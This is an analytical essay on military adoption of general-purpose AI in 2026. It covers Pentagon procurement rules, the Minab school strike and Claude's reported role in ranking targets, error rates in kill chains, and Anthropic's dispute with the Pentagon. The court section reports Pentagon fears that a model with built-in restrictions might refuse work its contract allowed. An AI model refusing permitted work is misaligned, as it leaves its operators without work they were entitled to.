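A Pentagon official quoted by Fortune (2026) said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. An error in such a report could embarrass the department, but the same error rate in a target list could kill people, so a single verdict on "military use" would be too crude.

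| Use | What an error could do | What could catch it | Evidence a buyer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a routine report | Mislead a reader until someone corrects it | The official who signs it | A few hundred checked drafts |
| Writing software | Anything from a delay to a fatal accident | Code review and tests | The same as for code written by people |
| Summarising intelligence | Send troops to the wrong place | An analyst who reads the originals | Tests on realistic reports, and regular checks in use |
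| Choosing or ranking targets | Kill civilians | Recent information from a separate source | A very low failure rate for the whole process, including its safeguards |

Nuclear licensing, which AI Now has also studied, is a civilian use that is hard to place in such a ranking. When a company uses generative AI to draft a reactor's safety documents, the output is paperwork, but engineers and regulators may rely on it. If the model underestimated how often dangerous pressure arises, as the chemical plant's designers did, the engineers would choose a safety valve that wasn't reliable enough. Engineers also find hazards while writing a safety case, as the Nimrod's engineers should have done, and they may miss some if they only proofread a finished draft.

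This doesn't rule out using AI in licensing. An engineer could write the analysis first and then have a model look for contradictions. If the model missed one, she would be no worse off than if she hadn't used it. The main concern is that someone might rely on the model's answer without checking it. The GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, has warned the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, that the source of an AI system's information may be unclear or inaccurate.

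### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon reached some of the critics' conclusions itself. In CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), the task force reported invented answers, security flaws and a shortage of good test methods. It told leaders to deploy the models only where they were well suited. It also wanted testers embedded in pilot projects and asked the department to adopt new TEVV techniques as they appeared. Khlaaf and Myers West are a little unfair to say it simply chose capability evaluations over traditional practice, but the summary sets no tolerable failure rate for any use.

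Its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, took on 15 uses, from command and control to software development. It planned to pilot four of them first, two in warfighting and two in administration, according to a release from the 315th Airlift Wing.

Deployment has since gone much further. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks, as ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports. In August it approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that xAI's Grok joined the same portal, GenAI.mil. Security testing normally looks for ways to break into a system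 or steal its data, so it doesn't establish whether staff can safely act on the system's answers.

The Pentagon's rules for software come closest to what the critics want. Since September 8, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, record which models and versions they used, and get a person's approval for any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the code must also go through much the same review as human-written code. These rules work because someone can inspect the code before it runs.

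The Defense Department's rules for buying language models, issued in October, require contractors to document their models' truthfulness and political neutrality. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice about an offending answer (MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). That deadline may be reasonable for a biased essay, but it would be far too slow if a model had produced a faulty target list.

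The GAO surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. A good hazard analysis should find risks, so the six reports of risks don't necessarily show poor practice. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because an army would need monitoring to discover that conditions in a war no longer matched those in its tests.

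Britain also has formal rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) accepts that the ministry needs assurance that suppliers' AI is safe and reliable. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that the ministry can't properly apply such requirements without buyers who have the technical skill to judge a model. According to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, a new task force called RAID has £100 million to speed up adoption, along with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. This need not weaken safety tests, but someone outside RAID will need to insist on them because the task force's job is to move quickly.

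### Gaza and the school in Minab

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is central to the critics' case, but much of the evidence is contested. Amnesty International and an independent UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, in part through a targeting system called Lavender. Cole and Wilkinson note that Israel denies the allegations. Lavender is not a general-purpose model. The reports of faulty translations are more relevant to such models, but they don't show how often a bad translation led to a strike.

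Khlaaf and Myers West also cite press reports that Israeli forces used mobile phone signals to estimate the number of civilians near a target. The method left out children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. The program could have counted every phone correctly and still given a dangerously low estimate, which is the kind of fault validation should find.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the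 official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times, as cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

AI's role is less certain. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, with Anthropic's Claude built in to rank targets. According to press reports, the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Cole and Wilkinson write that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the school as a target. But in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials who said the compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

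The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials familiar with it told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). If both accounts are true, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. A hazard analysis should have exposed this gap, because every hazard needs a control and someone responsible for it.

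The Minab case is evidence that the Pentagon had not assessed the whole system, including the databases and the people. It is much weaker evidence that Claude judges targets badly, because nobody has shown that Claude judged this target.

Better records of when armies use AI would help settle such disputes, because an army can't work out how often a model fails if it doesn't know when it used the model. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI in 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians.

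### Errors in a chain

Khlaaf and Myers West warn that errors accumulate along a "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. Suppose software translates a message, identifies the speaker, locates him, estimates how many civilians are nearby and ranks him as a target. If each step is right 95% of the time and fails independently of the others, all five are right

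0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the targets would have at least one error behind them.

Steps in a real chain rarely fail independently. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, all five would be right 95% of the time if the same bad recording caused every error, and 75% of the time if no two errors ever fell on the same target. Independence gives about 77%, which is close to the worst case.

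The calculation is an argument for checking between steps rather than against AI in particular, because it applies equally to five people who are each right 95% of the time. If a check after each step corrected four out of five errors, each step would be right 99% of the time and the whole chain 95% of the time. Using AI makes the chain less reliable if an army removes those checks to save time.

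### The human process as a yardstick

People already make mistakes when they translate messages and choose targets. A defender of military AI could say that the software should be judged by whether it makes more mistakes than people do. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the error at Minab, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

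Khlaaf and Myers West reject human error as a yardstick, partly because classic work on risk, such as Starr's, didn't compare reactors with people, who could not do a reactor's job. That is a weak reason to ignore human error in jobs that people do now. If the software is rejected, the old process continues with its own errors.

But the defender's comparison can also mislead if it covers only error rates. Suppose analysts approve 20 targets a day and 2% are wrong, which is one wrong target every two or three days. With AI, they approve 1,000 a day and 1% are wrong, which is ten a day. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets is 25 times as high. If commanders would have struck 1,000 sites a day without AI, at the 2% error rate, the software would have cut the number of wrong targets from 20 to 10. So the comparison depends on whether AI changes how many strikes an army carries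 out. In Iran, an order for an overwhelming assault reportedly shortened the time for checking targets.

The comparison also requires measurements on the same task. Military Times reports Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. That figure means little without the accuracy of human analysts looking at the same objects, and it measures object recognition rather than the ranking that Claude did.

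Human performance therefore works better as a minimum than as a limit, since software that does better than people may still be too dangerous.

### Human review and other safeguards

The Pentagon's main answer is that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). If human reviewers reliably caught the model's mistakes, its failure rate would matter much less. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same argument about guards.

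Reviewers need time to do this. One person who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets can approve them all in less than six hours. Spending an hour on each would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. An army with a large budget could afford that, so proper review is possible even at this speed. But Bloomberg's sources said cuts in civilian-protection staff contributed to the mistake at Minab.

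Reviewers also need information that the software doesn't have. At Minab, a reviewer who checked the target against the official database would have found the same outdated entry. A program that compared each target with public maps might have helped more, because it would have used a separate source. Some targeting experts now propose this, and Palantir has reportedly built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A map comparison is a conventional safeguard that engineers could test on thousands of known schools and hospitals.

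The Pentagon may change the role people now play in targeting. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. Under MIL-STD-882E, software with that much control would need more analysis and testing than software that only advises. If an army uses human approval to justify light testing, it has to repeat the assessment before dropping that approval.

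### Newer models and unfamiliar situations

In 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the neural networks behind general-purpose models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike those in their training data. Khlaaf and Myers West repeated the claim in 2025 and doubted that such models could cope with the confusion of war.

This claim no longer holds as an absolute. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, can't simply have memorised the previously unknown flaws it found in Firefox. A critic could reply that the model had seen many similar flaws in other programs. But if every new problem that resembles an old one counts as familiar, the claim hardly applies to war, since battles also resemble earlier battles. The critics' evidence of poor Arabic translation is also too old to settle how well today's models translate.

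AI Now still called military AI "brittle and flawed" in July 2026, when it announced its *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026). The Firefox result doesn't refute that, because a model can be useful for finding software flaws even when most of its suggestions are wrong. If only 1 in 100 attempts finds a real flaw, a programmer can test each suggestion and discard the other 99. An army can't test a target by striking it, and a model that is right about 99 targets in 100 would still put ten wrong ones in a list of 1,000.

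Improvement in a model can also lead people to check its output less, as the Codex team warned. A reviewer who reads 50 summaries a day will see two or three bad ones daily if the model fails 1 time in 20, and will learn to be suspicious. If the rate falls to 1 in 2,000, she will see one about every 40 days, and may have stopped reading closely by then.

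## The argument that safety language eased developers' turn to defence work

Khlaaf and Myers West believe that general-purpose models are unfit for war, so they have to explain why armed forces keep adopting them. Their explanation is safety co-option, the claim that AI developers have taken over the language and authority of safety in ways that lower safety standards. The argument is causal and runs roughly like this:

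1. Developers and some AI safety organisations warn of an AI arms race with China and of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Delay comes to look dangerous, so speed looks like safety.
2. No public body has set limits on AI risk, so the people who give these warnings also get to say which risks matter and how to test for them.
3. Their safety terms lead military buyers to think that a system meets established standards.
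4. Armed forces adopt systems that those standards would have kept out, and civilian fields such as policing and energy follow.
5. The systems fail or enemies compromise them, and the country that hurried to stay ahead ends up weaker.

The last step in the argument is the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the title of their paper. The argument does not assume that anyone was cynical, since they allow that developers may have weakened standards inadvertently.

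### How an arms race changes the sums

Suppose an army can field an AI system now or test it for another year. With invented numbers, its errors will kill 100 people if the army fields it now and 20 if it tests first. An official believes that a year's delay carries a 1% chance of letting a rival start a war that kills 100,000. The delay then costs

0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

expected deaths, far more than the 80 that testing would save. If the chance is 0.05%, the delay costs only 50, and testing is the better choice. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 0.05%, so whoever supplies that figure largely decides how much testing the army does.

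The calculation also depends on the untested system helping to prevent the war, which Khlaaf and Myers West doubt. A nuclear weapon can be demonstrated, but claims about a rival's AI are hard to verify, they add, because it is software and because people have often hidden how much human work lies behind such systems.

They support the claim that developers have gained authority over risk by citing press reports that technology companies funded congressional staff who worked on AI, and military projects that gave developers a part in designing evaluations. This is evidence of influence, but arms manufacturers also lobby governments, without talking about existential risk. To show that standards fell, they would need to compare decisions over time, for example by identifying a system that the Pentagon approved in 2025 but would have rejected in 2020. They offer no such comparison, and MIL-STD-882E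 still applies.

### The record from 2024 to 2025

After staff protests in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and pledged not to build AI for weapons. From 2024, however, the leading developers moved towards defence work.

| Date | Change | Main reason given | Safety language |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses but keeps one on developing weapons | Clearer rules, and room for work such as cyber defence | Some: a general rule against harming people remains |
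| November 2024 | Anthropic offers Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon | Faster analysis of large amounts of data | Yes: a promise of responsible AI |
| December 2024 | OpenAI and the arms maker Anduril agree to work on defence against drones | American leadership and the protection of troops | Yes, mostly in the sense of protecting people |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Global competition, in which democracies should lead | Yes: the news came with a report on responsible AI |
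| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | A focus on crime and national security | It drops the word "safety" |
| June and July 2025 | The Pentagon awards OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each | Strategic advantage over adversaries | Yes from Anthropic, little from the Pentagon |

Developers cited the race to justify some of these steps, but they did not give existential risk as the reason for any of them. They promised responsible conduct in general terms instead of pointing to a safety case or hazard analysis.

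Google's change fits the co-option argument best. Google DeepMind published the revised framework, with its improved definition of a safety case, on the same day, so a casual reader could have taken all the changes as a tightening of the rules. But Google issues its responsible AI report every year, and the timing doesn't show that the framework made the change easier.

Anthropic came closest to offering safety as a reason to buy. When it announced its 2025 contract, it said its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude suitable for national security work. Yet xAI got a contract with the same maximum value, days after its chatbot praised Hitler in posts. A buyer who relied on safety language would presumably have treated the two companies differently.

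The British renaming came three days after the US vice president, JD Vance, said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West blame the developers for this attitude too. They argue that the developers used "safety" so loosely that the word lost its connection to the reliability of power plants and became easy to dismiss. This is possible, but if their theory explains both a company's use of safety language and a politician's contempt for it, neither is strong evidence for the theory.

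### What Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 is a better test, because the two sides wanted different limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused two uses on February 26: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, and Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

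His objection to surveillance was about rights. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, since he thought frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" and would endanger troops and civilians. He did not rule such weapons out for good. He said they might prove critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make the models more reliable.

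A safety engineer would recognise Amodei's argument about weapons, which is the same one Khlaaf and Myers West make about fitness for a particular use. But Amodei gave no failure rate and did not say how reliable a model would have to be, so nobody outside the company can tell when his objection would no longer apply.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Erkul Dayanc's *US judge rules Trump administration’s blacklisting of Anthropic illegal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon objected to a private company making policy for the government. If both sides were candid, they were fighting over who would decide about future uses, not over anything the Pentagon had planned.

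### The ban and the lawsuits

Before the talks broke down, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second implies that Claude is essential.

On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. His post, reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and mocked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk from AI. The Pentagon and OpenAI announced their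 own deal at about the same time.

The formal designation followed in early March. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. Defence contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in military work (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

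Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results differ. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and struck it down on August 27. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes a thin technical case, consisting of a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum rested on the assumption that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery. The government later abandoned that assumption and also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

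The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Anthropic's good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make the model refuse work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

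Anthropic and the Pentagon meant different things by an unreliable model. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to act. Engineers also distinguish these failures. A valve that stays open when the pressure rises can kill people, while a valve that closes for no reason usually just stops production. In a war, however, the second kind of failure can also kill people, for example if a defence system refuses to fire at an incoming missile. A proper hazard analysis would have rated both failures, but neither side appears to have published one.

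In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In a supporting brief, 17 former national security officials warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government opposed the request. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

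For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies can use it. By September, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reported on December 1 that vetted public-sector security teams could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service. Some organisations in an earlier pilot said they had found at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many have been fixed. Still, finding flaws before an enemy does should make a country safer, so the prediction that fast adoption weakens security can't hold for every use.

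### Two readings of the dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon seems to refute the co-option argument. If developers use safety language to ease military adoption, Anthropic should have used it to present agreement to the Pentagon's terms as safe. Instead, it asked for a stricter limit than the Pentagon wanted, cited unreliability as one reason, and lost the work. Its safety language did not reassure the Pentagon either. Hegseth ridiculed it, and the D.C. Circuit counted the safeguards against the company. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank allied with Trump even cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon.

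On the other reading, the company was still deciding which risks were acceptable. Amodei opened his statement with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their "autocratic adversaries", which is arms-race reasoning. He was proud that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The day after the ban, American forces were using it to rank targets in Iran, which Anthropic's limits allowed because people still approved the strikes. No legislature had set those limits, and nobody had stated how many wrong targets would be acceptable.

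Anthropic's refusals are weak evidence for this second reading. They only stated the limits of the product, as a valve maker does by refusing to sell a valve for pressures it can't withstand, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier, as it did. Anthropic's agreement to supply a model that helps choose targets is better evidence, because it implied that the model was reliable enough for that job, and Khlaaf and Myers West can fairly ask who checked its reliability. The dispute therefore undermines their claim that developers' safety talk favours speed, but leaves their complaint about authority intact.

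The case also exposes a tension in the critics' position. They want public bodies to set stricter limits, but here it was the company that wanted the stricter limit, and the government wanted to make the decision. Allowing "any lawful use" is not the democratic deliberation they have in mind either, because Congress has written few limits on military AI. A Pentagon directive requires testing and human judgement for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

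OpenAI's experience complicates both readings. In principles quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If the Pentagon accepted these terms, the content of the limits can't fully explain its treatment of Anthropic. Judge Lin attributed that treatment to officials' desire to punish a critic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms may also differ in who can enforce them, but the quoted principles don't show whether they do.

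### Revenue, government demand and deterrence

Developers may have turned to defence for reasons unrelated to safety language. Money is one possible reason, though it explains Anthropic's conduct poorly. The company's contract was worth at most $200 million, and Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, which a company that only wanted revenue would have accepted. Indirect revenue may matter more, since defence contractors and other agencies tend to buy what the Pentagon has approved.

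Government demand explains more of developers' turn to defence work than safety language does. The Pentagon gave contracts of the same size, within weeks of one another, to four rival companies with very different attitudes to safety. In 2026, it insisted on its terms and punished the company that refused. Demand doesn't explain why developers talked about responsibility, but perhaps they were addressing their own staff. Google's staff had stopped a military project in 2018, and safety language might help a company persuade its engineers that defence work is acceptable, even if it doesn't influence the buyer. That would still be a kind of co-option, though a different one from the deception of military officials that Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

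Some executives may sincerely believe that democracies need AI to deter their enemies. Anthropic's willingness to give up Chinese revenue suggests sincerity, but it doesn't rule out self-interest, because the company also benefits if Chinese competitors fall behind. Sincerity would not rebut the co-option argument anyway, because an executive who honestly overestimates the danger of delay will still test too little.

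### People who fear existential risk and oppose racing

Many people who worry about existential risk want AI development to slow down. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, has opposed autonomous weapons since 2015 and called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Khlaaf and Myers West put AI companies and "AI safety"-focused organisations in one group, which blurs the division between the companies and people who want them to slow down.

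Fear of extinction is a reason to hurry only when combined with the belief that a less careful rival will build the technology anyway. Without that belief, the natural response to a technology that might kill everyone is to build it slowly or not at all. Anthropic reasoned about rivals in this way when it dropped its promise to pause, and a general who had never heard of existential risk could reason the same way about missiles. The critics' argument therefore depends mostly on the belief in a race, and it would be almost as strong if its first step left out existential risk.

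They could reply that the opponents of racing have lost. Governments adopted the tests and vocabulary that safety researchers developed but ignored their calls to slow down. That fairly describes much of 2024 and 2025, but it shows that governments took what suited them, which again points to government demand as the reason for developers' turn to defence work.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

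Procurement files would be the most useful evidence. If they show that officials shortened or skipped tests because a developer had a safety framework, the claim about false assurance would be right, at least in those cases. If officials cited only price, speed and China, safety language probably made little difference to them. Researchers could also compare how much testing the Pentagon required of Anthropic and of xAI. If the co-option argument is right, the Pentagon should have asked fewer questions of the company with the more elaborate safety vocabulary.

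Companies' internal messages would help test the version about staff. They might show whether managers expected staff to resist a defence contract and used safety language to overcome that resistance, or whether safety teams had a real chance to say no. Testing the claim about falling standards would require the failure rates that the Pentagon accepted for comparable software before and after 2024.

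The lawsuits have already made some records public, including emails between Amodei and the Pentagon official who wrote the four-page memorandum, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. But these records concern how the Pentagon dropped a supplier. Records of how it approved Claude for military work in 2024 would be better evidence about co-option.
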